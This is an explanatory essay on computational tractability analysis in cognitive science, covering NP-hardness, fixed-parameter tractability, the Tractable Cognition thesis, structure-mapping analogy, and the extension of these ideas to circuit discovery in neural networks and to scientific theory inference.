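# Tractability analysis from cognitive science as a framework for interpreting neural networks

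## What are tractability, levels of explanation and circuits?

Tractability analysis uses computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that ranks tasks by the time and memory they demand. It asks whether any procedure could carry out a task with realistic resources once the task grows large. Some cognitive scientists use it to judge theories of the mind, and they count it against a theory if it requires people to compute something that no realistic brain could. Since about 2023, researchers from the same tradition have applied this mathematics to artificial neural networks, the layered systems of simple numerical units behind current AI, and especially to the task of finding which parts of a network account for its behaviour. Their arguments also draw on an account of levels of explanation from the study of vision and on a few terms for the internal parts of networks.

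### Problems, growth and hardness

A computational problem precisely specifies the inputs and the correct output for each, but not how to compute it. In multiplication, for example, the input is a pair of numbers and the output is their product. An algorithm is a method that gives the correct output for every input, and one problem usually has many algorithms, some far slower than others. According to *Computational Complexity* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the computer scientist Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that difficulty is nonetheless a property of the function itself, just as some functions are impossible to compute on any machine.

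Complexity theorists measure how the number of steps a method takes grows with the size of its input. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes roughly n² steps, which is polynomial growth, meaning n raised to some fixed power. A method that tries every subset of n things takes 2ⁿ steps, which is exponential growth. At n = 10 the two methods take about 100 and 1,024 steps, but at n = 100 they take about 10,000 and 1.3 × 10³⁰. Faster machines barely help with exponential growth. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster can handle an input about 32 times longer if the method takes n² steps, but only about ten items longer if it takes 2ⁿ. A problem is therefore usually defined as tractable if it has a polynomial-time algorithm. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have one.

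Besold and Robere (2013) argue in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence* that hardness results are relevant to finite systems such as brains and computers, even though these results concern inputs that grow without bound. They read a hardness result as a limit on the size of the inputs that a finite system can solve comfortably. This limit depends on the problem and may be high enough not to matter.

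A running example comes from the textbook *Parameterized Algorithms* (Cygan, Fomin and colleagues, 2016). A doorman has a guest list of 1,000 people and a list of the pairs who will fight if both get in. Can he prevent every fight by turning away at most ten people? This is the vertex cover problem, which asks for k points in a network such that every link touches at least one of them. The people are the points and the feuds are the links. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to split the guest list into admitted and rejected, or about 10³⁰¹, which is far too many to go through. But checking a proposed set of ten names is easy, because the doorman only has to make sure that each feuding pair includes at least one of them.

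NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody knows whether the reverse holds, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Nearly all specialists think it doesn't, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that many regard this conjecture, P ≠ NP, as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

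A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Vertex cover is NP-hard, and because it also belongs to NP, it is called "NP-complete". We can prove that a problem is NP-hard using a reduction, which is an efficient translation of one problem into another. Suppose the doorman wants to know whether the guest list contains a group of k people who are all friends with one another, which is the clique problem. He can turn this into a vertex cover problem by listing every pair who are *not* friends and treating those pairs as the feuds. A group of k mutual friends contains none of these pairs, so every pair includes at least one of the other n − k guests, who therefore form a vertex cover. Conversely, if n − k guests form a vertex cover, the remaining k are all friends. A fast algorithm for vertex cover would therefore give a fast one for clique, and because clique is NP-hard,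 vertex cover must be too. To show that a new problem is hard, one must translate a known hard problem *into* it, not the reverse.

Such results have two limits. They are conditional, because an NP-hard problem lacks a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP. They also concern the worst case, so a problem with no algorithm that is both fast and correct on all allowed inputs may still have one that is fast on most inputs, or on those that come up in practice. For example, satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, is NP-complete, but programs for it work reasonably well in practice, as *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) acknowledges. Studying typical inputs instead requires specifying which inputs are typical. Without fairly specific assumptions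 about that, worst-case complexity is often the more reliable measure of difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*.

### When only part of the input is large

The doorman's problem is NP-hard, but a laptop can solve it in a fraction of a second when the limit is ten rejections. This is because the running time grows exponentially with the rejection limit, not with the size of the guest list.

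The obvious method is to try every set of ten people out of 1,000. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ such sets, so at a billion sets a second the search would take about eight million years. A better method uses the fact that the doorman must settle every feud and can settle one only by turning away one of the two people in it. He picks any feud and considers two cases, one for each person he could turn away. Each case leaves him nine rejections. Within each case he picks another unsettled feud and splits again. After ten rounds he has used up his rejections, so the tree of cases has at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, branches at the bottom.

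Each branch requires a pass through the people and feuds, which can be shortened by first removing anyone with more than ten feuds. These people have to be removed, since keeping one would mean removing all of their opponents, at least eleven people. Everyone left has at most ten feuds, and a pass takes on the order of 10,000 steps. The whole search takes about ten million steps.

This is what computer scientists mean by fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT. The parameter is a number k read off the input, here the permitted number of rejections. A problem is FPT for that parameter if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where f can grow arbitrarily fast but c is a constant that does not depend on k. For the doorman's search, f(k) is roughly 2ᵏ · k and c is 1. Trying all sets takes about nᵏ steps. Because k is in the exponent of n, each extra rejection multiplies the work by roughly the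 size of the guest list. *A Basic Parameterized Complexity Primer* describes the guiding idea as finding which aspect of a problem makes the running time explode, then seeing whether that aspect can be controlled.

Extending the preliminary step gives another way to understand FPT. Once nobody has more than ten feuds, ten rejections can settle at most 100 of them. If more than 100 remain, the answer is no. If 100 or fewer remain, they involve at most 200 people, and the doorman can admit everyone else. The size of the remaining problem depends only on k, whether the list began with 1,000 names or a million. Besold and Robere cite a theorem that a problem is FPT if and only if some polynomial-time procedure can shrink its inputs to a size bounded in terms of k.

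Some problems seem to resist this treatment, and clique is the standard example. Checking every set of k people for k mutual friends takes about nᵏ steps, and nobody has found an algorithm that removes k from the exponent. Ordinary NP-hardness can't explain this, because nᵏ is polynomial for any fixed k, even 100. Complexity theorists therefore use a second conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], which serves the same purpose as P ≠ NP in the ordinary theory. W[1] is a class of parameterized problems that contains FPT. If the conjecture holds, no W[1]-hard problem is FPT for the chosen parameter. Clique with parameter k is W[1]-hard.

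Clique can be W[1]-hard while vertex cover is fixed-parameter tractable, even though the translation above connects them, because the translation does not keep the parameter small. It turns a search for k friends into a search for a cover of n − k people. With 1,000 guests and k = 10, the cover has 990 members, and a tree of 2⁹⁹⁰ branches is too large to search. A reduction that carries W[1]-hardness across has to keep the new parameter small whenever the old one is small.

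Whether a problem is FPT also depends on the parameter. In *Parameterized Algorithms*, the clique problem becomes FPT when the parameter is the largest number of friends that any one person has. If nobody has more than 20, one can take each person in turn and try every subset of that person's friends, in time that grows linearly with the number of guests. So a claim that a problem is fixed-parameter intractable is incomplete unless it names the parameter. For some parameters, even small values don't help. Splitting guests among k bars so that no feuding pair shares one is already NP-hard for three bars.

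When an exact answer is too hard to compute, an efficient algorithm may still find one that is provably close to the best. For example, we can find a vertex cover at most twice the smallest possible size by repeatedly picking a feud in which neither person has been turned away and turning both away. Some problems are hard even to approximate. A proof of inapproximability shows that, if conjectures like the two above hold, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a stated margin of the best.

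### Marr's levels

The British neuroscientist David Marr, whose book on vision appeared in 1982, distinguished three kinds of questions about any system that processes information. He illustrated them with a cash register.

The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill: the order in which goods reach the till does not change the total, and buying nothing costs nothing. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and how the machine represents numbers. One register may add decimal digits from right to left and carry the one, while another works in binary. The implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as toothed wheels or transistors. The levels constrain each other only loosely, since two registers can compute the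 same sums by different procedures, and the same procedure can run on wheels or transistors.

Complexity theory applies to the first of these levels. A computational-level theory of a mental capacity, such as recognising a face or planning a route, specifies inputs and outputs, so it is a computational problem as defined above. If the problem is NP-hard, its hardness applies to every algorithm that might solve it, including those nobody has thought of. A researcher can therefore test a theory of what the mind computes without knowing how the brain computes it. This possibility underlies the Tractable Cognition thesis, the claim that human cognitive capacities are limited to tractable functions.

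### Networks, circuits and ablation

Theorists usually analyse the multi-layer perceptron first. This network consists of units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the results and a fixed number called its bias. If the total is positive, the unit passes it on; otherwise it passes on zero. Training sets the weights and biases. Multi-layer perceptrons also form a large part of the transformer, the design behind current language models, which is one reason Adolfi and colleagues give for starting with them.

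A toy example shows what can be found inside a neural network. It has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and three middle units. Units 1 and 2 are duplicates that each compute A + B − 1, and unit 3 computes A − B. Each middle unit passes on its total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output unit gives 1 if the three numbers it receives add up to at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

| A | B | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
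|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A circuit is a subset of a network's units, with the connections among them, that a researcher proposes is responsible for some behaviour. In the last row, where both inputs are 1, unit 1 together with the inputs and the output is enough to produce the right answer, so these form a circuit for that behaviour on that input. The same circuit fails on the third row, because without unit 3 the output is 0 instead of the whole network's 1. The circuit is therefore correct locally, on the input under study, but not globally, over all possible inputs. Units 1 and 3 together reproduce the network's output on all four rows.

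Ablation means switching units off, usually by setting their output to zero, and watching what changes. Ablating unit 1 in the full network does not change the last row, because unit 2 does the same job. Inside the small circuit, where unit 2 is absent, ablating unit 1 breaks the behaviour. Whether a unit matters thus depends on which other units are present, even in a network with three units in the middle. Critics of the method also object that zero is a somewhat arbitrary value and may misrepresent how the network normally runs. Many researchers prefer to substitute the unit's average output, or its output on some other input.

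Inner interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network by its internal workings in this way, and it is largely the same as mechanistic interpretability. Much of it rests on the hypothesis that a network carries out each of its capabilities through a small subnetwork. If that is right, an engineer who wants to know why a model gave some answer could study a few dozen units instead of millions. Adolfi and colleagues hope this work will produce short descriptions or explanations of what a network does, and precise ways to predict and control it. They list applications such as making systems safer, finding vulnerabilities, and removing unnecessary units.

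With three units in the middle, there are eight subsets to try. With 1,000 there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the same number that was too many for the doorman to check. The question also has much the same form as his: is there a set of at most k units that reproduces this output? This is a circuit query, a question about circuits posed as a computational problem. We can ask whether it is NP-hard, whether it is FPT and for which parameters, and whether an approximation is feasible.

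Two claims about intractability in neural networks need separate proofs. The first is that *interpreting* a network can be intractable. The input to this problem is a trained network whose weights can all be inspected, and the required output is a circuit. The second, which the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued for in 2024, is that *learning* a humanlike system can be intractable. The input here is a sample of human behaviour, and the output is a system that behaves in the same way. A network might be easy to train but infeasible to interpret, or so hard to train that nobody ever has one to interpret. Adolfi and colleagues, who work on the first claim, remark that the formal problems in the two areas are different enough that results in one are difficult to predict from results in the other.

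## Why should a theory of the mind be tractable, and how is that tested?

Cognitive scientists applied complexity theory to theories of the mind decades before anyone applied it to the insides of neural networks. Their argument has four premises:

1. People exercise some capacity, such as seeing an analogy or deciding what to believe, on inputs of realistic size.
2. They do it with a brain, which is a finite physical system with limited time and memory.
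3. According to some theory, exercising the capacity consists in computing a certain function over a certain range of inputs.
4. Computing that function over that range takes more time or memory than any brain has.

If all four are true, the theory is false or incomplete. Either people compute some other function, or they compute this one only on a narrower range of inputs that the theorist has not yet described.

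The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the third only restates the theory under examination, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth. An NP-hardness proof supports that premise only if P ≠ NP, and only if lacking a polynomial-time algorithm is a good proxy for needing more computational resources than any brain has. Much of the debate has been about whether a better proxy exists.

An earlier, weaker constraint is that the human mind can solve only computable problems. *Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science* (Isaac, Szymanik and Verbrugge, 2014) starts from this claim. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. We can therefore reject any theory that says people can do this, without needing an experiment. But many implausible theories pass this test. In her doctoral dissertation, *Tractable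 Cognition*, van Rooij (2003) calculates that a method taking 2ⁿ steps for n items would need about 4 × 10¹⁸ years for 100 items at 10,000 steps a second, even though it is computable. She therefore adopts the stronger Tractable Cognition thesis, but first leaves "tractable" undefined so that she can compare rival definitions.

### Two definitions of tractable

From the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon insisted that theories of human choice must respect the limits of time and memory. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had hardness results for theories of reasoning, vision and language. In 2001, the philosopher Marcello Frixione generalized this work into the claim that cognitive functions are among those computable in polynomial time, which van Rooij named the P-Cognition thesis.

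Researchers who broadly agreed that a theory of the mind should be tractable still disagreed about what to do with one that wasn't. In 1993, the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater urged their colleagues to give up logic-based models of everyday reasoning because checking whether a set of beliefs is logically consistent is NP-hard. Van Rooij objects that a hardness result applies to one function and doesn't refute the whole framework used to define it. Oaksford and Chater admit that the framework they preferred, Bayesian inference, in which people reason with probabilities, faces the same problem. Besold and Robere similarly complain that intractability helped drive researchers in the field from logic to probability, even though finding the most probable explanation for a set of observations is also NP-hard.

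Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt kept an NP-hard theory of how people form coherent beliefs, and supposed that people compute it using quick approximate methods. Hector Levesque, who worked on logic, and John Tsotsos, who worked on vision, narrowed their theories until they seemed tractable. Van Rooij sides with Levesque and Tsotsos, arguing that if people cannot compute a function in its general form, the theorist should find out which restricted version they do compute.

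A dispute over Tsotsos's work shows how the P-Cognition thesis can mislead. He modelled visual search as comparing an image with a target, both made of pixels. Each pixel gets two numbers, one for how far its brightness differs from the target's and one for how strongly the two correlate. The viewer must find a set of pixels whose total difference does not exceed a set maximum and whose total correlation reaches a set minimum. In 1989 Tsotsos proved that this problem is NP-hard when the viewer has no hints about where to look. He concluded that the work required must grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

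Paul Kube replied that it need not. An algorithm can go through the pixels one at a time and record, for every possible total difference, the highest total correlation reached so far. The number of steps grows in proportion to the largest brightness value times the square of the number of pixels. For an image of 10,000 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, that is about 26 billion simple steps, which a laptop can do in less than a minute. Trying every set of pixels would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sets. The problem is hard only when brightness values are astronomically large, which the theory as stated allows. A psychologist who insisted on polynomial time would therefore have rejected the theory because of inputs that no eye receives.

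Van Rooij argues that the P-Cognition thesis risks excluding true theories. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, van Rooij (2008) recommends replacing it with the FPT-Cognition thesis, the claim that cognitive functions are fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice. Kube's algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable, with the largest brightness value as the parameter.

Both halves of the new definition matter, because a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm can still be too slow for a brain to use if the parameter is large. Suppose an algorithm takes 2ᵏ · n steps, the input has 1,000 items, and the system takes 10,000 steps a second. With k = 10 it finishes in under two minutes, but with k = 20 it needs 29 hours.

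A defender of the P-Cognition thesis could argue that it needs no revision, because the visual search problem becomes polynomial once brightness is capped at 256. Van Rooij responds that capping a parameter is too easy. Capping k at 10 also makes an algorithm that takes nᵏ steps polynomial, but on 1,000 items it would still need about 3 × 10¹⁸ years. The FPT-Cognition thesis rules out such an algorithm because an FPT algorithm keeps k out of the exponent of n. The thesis is therefore stricter than requiring polynomial time at each fixed value of k, but less strict than requiring polynomial time overall.

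Some psychologists think that even polynomial time is too loose a limit. Laura Martignon and Michael Schmitt wrote in 1999 that tasks needing more than quadratic time already looked excessively complicated to them. To these researchers, allowing exponential growth in any quantity is a step backwards. But when k = 10 and n = 1,000, a method that takes 2ᵏ + n steps needs about 2,000 of them, while a quadratic method needs a million. Which method is faster depends on the sizes of k and n that occur in practice, so it can't be determined from the labels "polynomial" and "exponential" alone.

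Van Rooij acknowledges that the new thesis is less precise than the old one. Every problem on her list is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the size of the whole input, so the thesis has content only when there is independent evidence that the parameter is small. Psychologists have to find that evidence, because mathematical analysis shows only how fast the running time grows with k, not how large k gets. She wanted the thesis to prompt this research and did not offer it as a litmus test. This lowers the risk of rejecting a true theory, but it also makes the thesis harder to refute, since a defender of an intractable theory can always keep looking for a suitable parameter.

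Besold and Robere applied the requirement to artificial intelligence in 2013. Their Tractable AGI thesis is that models of cognitive capacities in AI should also be fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice. They propose using it to decide which models deserve further work, because computers, like brains, are finite.

### The method, worked through on analogy

To apply the thesis to a particular theory, which van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) explain at book length in *Cognition and Intractability*, a researcher does roughly this:

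1. State the theory as a function, with its inputs and the output it assigns to each.
2. Find out whether the function is NP-hard to compute over all the inputs that the theory allows.
3. If it is, list the parameters, meaning features of the input that might stay small while the input grows.
4. Prove for which parameters, alone or in combination, the function is fixed-parameter tractable.
5. Check whether those parameters are small in the situations where people succeed, and whether people do worse when they are large.

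A well-developed example is the structure-mapping theory of analogy, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983. Van Rooij, Evans and colleagues analysed it in 2008 in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*.

One example of an analogy is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. The description of the solar system contains two objects, the sun and a planet, and relations between them: the sun attracts the planet, the sun is more massive, and the planet revolves around the sun. It also contains relations between these relations, because the attraction and the difference in mass together cause the planet to revolve. The description of the atom contains a nucleus, an electron and a similar set of relations. According to Gentner, seeing the analogy means mapping one description onto the other.

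As a function, the theory takes two such descriptions and outputs the best consistent mapping between them. A mapping is consistent if each element has at most one partner and, whenever two relations are partners, the things they relate are partners too. The more higher-order relations, such as causes, a mapping preserves, the better it is. This is why we pair the sun with the nucleus and ignore the fact that only the sun is hot.

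Two descriptions with six elements each allow 13,327 candidate mappings, and with 18 elements each the number exceeds the seconds since the Big Bang. In 1997 Tony Veale and Mark Keane published a proof that structure mapping is NP-hard. The proof matters because, as with the doorman's guest list, a large number of candidates does not by itself make the problem hard. If P ≠ NP, people cannot be computing the function for every input the theory allows.

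Gentner, Brian Falkenhainer and Kenneth Forbus had already reported in 1989 that their structure-mapping program ran more slowly on an analogy between a composer with an orchestra and a general with an army than on the atom analogy. They suspected that the slowdown came from repetition and from "flat" descriptions, which have few relations between relations. Graeme Halford and colleagues had separately argued that working memory limits how many things a single relation can connect in a person's mind, a limit that might keep the task manageable.

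A program's running time can't settle such questions, because a different algorithm might be fast on the inputs that make the program slow. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore looked for proofs about the problem itself. The table gives the value of several features in each analogy, using the larger value where the two descriptions differ. It also shows whether a small value of each feature is enough to make structure mapping fixed-parameter tractable.

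| Feature of the descriptions | Atom and solar system | Composer and general | Enough if small? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements in the larger description | 11 | 11 | Yes, trivially |
| Elements in the smaller description | 9 | 11 | No |
| Levels of relations about relations | 4 | 1 | No |
| Flatness (elements divided by levels) | 3 | 11 | No |
| Uses of the same relation name | 2 | 3 | No |
| Things that one relation connects | 2 | 2 | No |
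| Objects | 2 | 6 | Yes |

Most of the earlier guesses fail. Flatness doesn't explain the difficulty, and neither do repeated names, the number of levels or the number of things one relation can connect, even when all three are small together. Limiting the size of the larger description removes the difficulty, but only because it limits the entire input. Limiting the number of objects also removes it, and this is the feature that differs in the right direction between the two analogies, with two objects in the easy one and six in the hard one. The larger description has 11 elements in both, so its size can't account for the difference.

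The role of objects is easiest to see when a relation can pair only with another of the same name. Suppose the sun is already paired with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. Then "the sun attracts the planet" can pair only with "the nucleus attracts the electron". Once those relations are paired, the relations about them can be paired too, and so on upwards. It is therefore enough to try each way of pairing the objects and build up from there. Counting those that leave some objects unpaired, there are seven ways with two objects on each side, 13,327 with six, and about 235 million with ten. Adding more relations lengthens each attempt only polynomially. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof of tractability also covers relations whose arguments have no fixed order, such as "and".

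Under this analysis, structure-mapping theory can still be correct, provided that people find the best analogy only when the descriptions contain few objects. The explanation of the program's behaviour is less certain than the proofs because it is based on two analogies. A problem can also have several independent sources of difficulty, as van Rooij and colleagues note, so a feature that nobody has listed might explain the slowdown just as well.

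### Tests on people

The restricted theory predicts that people should find good analogies quickly when there are few objects, and do worse as objects are added. *Why is a raven like a writing desk?* (2015), a student thesis at Radboud University in Nijmegen, reports a behavioural experiment that tested this. Participants had to match squares on one half of a screen to the corresponding squares on the other half. When there were more squares, they took longer and chose less optimal mappings. The paper presents these results as support for the FPT-Cognition thesis.

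The support is weak, because almost any theory of the task, including those on which the work grows only polynomially, predicts that people will take longer and make more mistakes when there are more squares. The FPT account differs by distinguishing objects from everything else. If it is right, adding relations while holding the number of objects fixed should make the task only a little harder, while each added object should increase the difficulty by a growing amount. The test is harder to interpret because the sources define the parameter differently. The thesis describes it as the number of objects in the match, whereas the 2008 proof counts all the objects in the descriptions, including unmatched ones.

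In *Tractability and the computational mind*, Szymanik and Verbrugge (2018) survey evidence from other parts of psychology. One of their main examples is how people learn new categories. In 1961 Roger Shepard and colleagues taught participants six kinds of category, each built from three yes-or-no features, such as whether a shape is black, large or square. Each category had four members and four non-members. The easiest depended on a single feature, and the next easiest on two, for example "black and large, or neither". The hardest contained everything with an even number of the three features, and participants made the most errors and took the longest to learn it. The other three fell in between.

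In 2000 Jacob Feldman proposed an explanation for this order. For each category, he counted the features, including repeats, in the shortest logical formula that picks out its members. The easiest category has a count of 1, the two-feature category 4, the three intermediate ones 4, 5 and 6, and the hardest 10. He then tested 76 new categories and found that the measure accounted for half of the variation in difficulty.

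This result supports the idea that a formal measure of a problem can predict how hard people find it, but it is only indirect evidence about tractability. Feldman measured the length of a description rather than how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger, and Szymanik and Verbrugge acknowledge that he did not deal directly with the border between tractable and intractable problems. Finding the shortest formula is itself intractable, so the measure can't be a literal account of what learners do.

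Later work fits the thesis less well. If people represent categories in a language that allows any combination of "and", "or" and "not", then some reasoning about those categories is NP-hard. A defender of tractability can suppose that people use a more restricted language, such as Horn clauses, a class of simple formulas for which satisfiability is easy to decide. But when Steven Piantadosi and colleagues compared languages of both kinds in 2016, the intractable ones fitted people's responses better than Horn clauses did. Szymanik and Verbrugge reply that the study used slightly different tasks from Feldman's and left other tractable languages untested. They also report a mismatch in social reasoning, where people have to work out what others know or intend. The tasks that people find hard do not match those that complexity theory classes as hard, even when the analysis takes parameters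 into account.

### Objections and replies

The most direct objection is that people plainly do solve intractable problems. They reason, plan and recognise objects without apparent effort, and the best available models of these capacities are often NP-hard. Van Rooij answers in the dissertation that either the model or the definition of tractability is wrong. Isaac and colleagues similarly argue that when people seem to perform a task that has no efficient solution, this is evidence that they are really solving a different and simpler problem. The answer is consistent, but it means that no single feat of human intelligence can count against the thesis, only a long record of failure to find tractable descriptions. Van Rooij accepts this, saying that if human cognition systematically defied every such description, we would have reason to doubt that cognition is computation at all.

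Another objection is that everyday inputs are small, so growth rates don't matter. A student in a logic exam might have to check a formula of 18 symbols, and we can't use complexity theory to determine how hard one formula of that length is. Van Rooij agrees that intractability is no problem where the whole input is small, and the FPT-Cognition thesis already allows for such cases. Szymanik and Verbrugge add that the inputs people handle have no fixed upper limit. They compare the assumption of unlimited size to the point masses of Newtonian physics, which do not exist but make the analysis possible. Both replies are reasonable, but a critic can still argue that the relevant inputs are small for a particular theory.

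Van Rooij argues convincingly that working in parallel would not let the brain escape the limits of exponential-time methods. Many people first object that brains are nothing like Turing machines, the simple step-by-step devices on which complexity theorists base their definitions. But S processors make a task at most S times faster, so adding them helps no more than using a faster machine. If every one of the brain's 86 billion or so neurons, roughly 2³⁶, did a useful step at the same moment, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps for n items could handle only about 36 more items in the same time. To keep up with exponential growth, the number of processors would also have to grow exponentially, and a skull could not hold that many.

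Most computer scientists accept the invariance thesis, which says that any realistic computing machine, including a neural network, can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. The thesis is a conjecture, but the known exceptions look physically implausible. For example, some theoretical networks can outdo Turing machines if their units carry numbers of unlimited precision, but Isaac and colleagues point out that thermal noise rules out such precision in any physical system, including the brain.

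Randomness does not help much either. Complexity theorists define NP using "non-deterministic" machines, which count as solving a problem if at least one of their possible sequences of steps leads to the right answer, however many others there are. A real device that chooses its steps at random, as a noisy brain might, could have only a tiny chance of choosing the right sequence.

A more serious objection to worst-case analysis is that a function can be NP-hard because of strange inputs that nobody ever meets. Van Rooij replies that anyone who believes this is proposing a narrower problem that excludes those inputs, and that the narrower problem has its own worst case to analyse. Sometimes that works well. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find a short route through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Szymanik and Verbrugge note that it is trivial if all the cities lie on a circle, and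 fixed-parameter tractable for the number of cities inside the circle. The easy inputs have a recognisable shape, so a theorist can say that people solve the problem when few cities lie inside the circle.

Her reply works less well if the hard inputs are rare and scattered among easy ones with no visible pattern, because then no obvious parameter separates them. Van Rooij also argues that worst-case and average-case difficulty are often similar. Searching a list of n numbers for one of them takes n steps at worst and about n/2 on average, and searching all subsets of n things takes 2ⁿ steps at worst and about half that on average. Both examples assume an exhaustive search and an answer that is equally likely to be anywhere. She grants that the two measures can differ much more when some inputs are much more common than others. So a hardness proof shows that a theory is too broad as stated,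 but not whether people compute the function on the inputs they usually meet.

Van Rooij accepts that people may only approximate the function, provided the approximation comes with a guarantee. She asks the theorist to write the permitted margin of error into the theory. The capacity might then be finding an explanation at most ten per cent less probable than the best one, and the approximation algorithm would compute exactly what the theory requires. This can save a theory, but only if someone proves that the revised problem is tractable, and often it isn't. In a conference talk, *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity*, van Rooij (2018) lists results by her colleague Johan Kwisthout about Bayesian inference. It is NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum. It is also NP-hard to find one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold,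 for any threshold between 0 and 1, and to find one that resembles the most probable explanation.

Heuristics are quick methods without any such guarantee, and psychologists often invoke them. Van Rooij thinks it is inconsistent to say that an intractable theory correctly describes *what* people compute while a heuristic explains *how* they compute it. If the function is intractable and the heuristic is fast, the heuristic must give a different output on at least some inputs, so it computes a different function. Suppose a psychologist claims that doormen always find the smallest group to turn away, and that they do it by repeatedly rejecting whoever has the most feuds. That procedure is fast, but it sometimes rejects more people than necessary. If doormen use it, they don't always find the smallest group, so the psychologist has to choose between the two claims.

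This reply is logically correct, and it is van Rooij's most important one because it blocks the easiest way of keeping an intractable theory. In practice, its importance depends on how often the heuristic's outputs differ from the original function's. A heuristic that gave the wrong answer on one input in a million would still be a different theory, but experiments would be unlikely to tell the two apart. The reply is also weaker against someone who uses the function as a standard of good reasoning without claiming that people compute it. Van Rooij agrees that such standards need not be tractable, though she doubts the point of judging people by a standard that no physical system could meet.

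The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues avoid the inconsistency by making the heuristics themselves the theory. They propose that the mind has an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules suited to particular situations, and they share van Rooij's premise that models must be tractable in the real world as well as in the laboratory. Every rule in the toolbox is fast, so the theory passes the test, but it doesn't explain how people came to have the right rules. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue that the toolbox theory moves the intractability from the mind to evolution. They say the same of the proposals that people make the best use of limited mental resources and that the mind consists of many specialised modules.

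In a 2018 talk, van Rooij calculated how many toolboxes are possible in a very simple world with ten yes-or-no cues and 50 possible actions. If a toolbox consists of three short heuristics and a rule for choosing among them, there are about 2 × 10²⁷. But evolution did not have to find the best one. If each cue is true half the time, a toolbox acts correctly in half of all situations once it has three particular actions and five particular cues right, and there are only about 10¹⁰ possible combinations of these. That number grows drastically when some cues are rarely true. The difficulty of the search therefore depends on how good the toolbox had to be and what the world was like, so the number of possible toolboxes does not by itself prove that the search is intractable.

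## How did the analysis move from minds to the scientists who study them?

The toolbox calculation modelled evolution as a search through possible minds to determine how hard that search would be. Scientists who try to explain the mind also use their own minds to search through possible theories. In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) therefore applied complexity theory to cognitive scientists. They treated the researcher as a computing system that takes in data about how something behaves and outputs an explanation of that behaviour.

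When a theory implies that a capacity people plainly have, such as seeing analogies, is intractable, van Rooij faults the theory. But nobody has yet explained human cognition, so no success contradicts a proof that explaining it is intractable. Such a proof instead counts against the hope that some general method will find the explanation.

### Dr Conjectura's problem

Recent reforms in psychology followed the discovery that many published findings could not be replicated, and they aim to reduce uncertainty about which effects are real. Rich and colleagues asked what would still be hard if there were no uncertainty left. They imagine a scientist, Dr Conjectura, who faces almost none of the usual difficulties. Conjectura's observations contain no errors. We may even suppose that all the facts are available, present and future, and that only one acceptable theory fits them.

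The data are a list of pairs, each consisting of a situation and something the system did in it. Conjectura also has background assumptions, which limit the kinds of function the system might be computing, and a scientific language in which to write explanations. The inference problem is then:

- **Given:** a data set D, produced by an unknown function of the assumed kind, and a maximum length K.
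- **Find:** a description, at most K long, of a function of that kind that is consistent with D. If there is none, answer "none".

The limit K exists because an explanation has to fit into an article or a book. A function is consistent with the data if it allows the observed behaviour in every situation in the list.

In this version, Conjectura must find an explanation at Marr's computational level. In a parallel version, Conjectura must find an algorithm, written in something like a programming language that includes only steps the system could carry out. Solving one version does not necessarily solve the other, because a description of a function need not contain a method for computing it, and a short program may compute a function that has no short description in the language of the computational-level theory.

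Suppose Conjectura studies how people choose from menus and assumes that each person assigns every option a value and picks any option whose value reaches some threshold. The task is to find values and a threshold that fit the recorded choices. Because the assumptions are so narrow, this is a matter of fitting a model to data. If they were much weaker, for example that people compute some tractable function, the task would amount to inventing a theory.

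### What the theorems prove

Without a limit on description length, the problem is uncomputable for some languages, even if every function they can describe is tractable. Conjectura could check all descriptions in order of length and would eventually find one that fits, if one existed. If none existed, the search would never end, and for these languages no other method always gives the right answer.

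With a limit, there are only finitely many descriptions to try, so the problem becomes computable. But for some languages it still has no polynomial-time algorithm, again even when all the functions are tractable. Conjectura can, however, check a proposed explanation against the data in polynomial time. All these results also hold for the version about algorithms.

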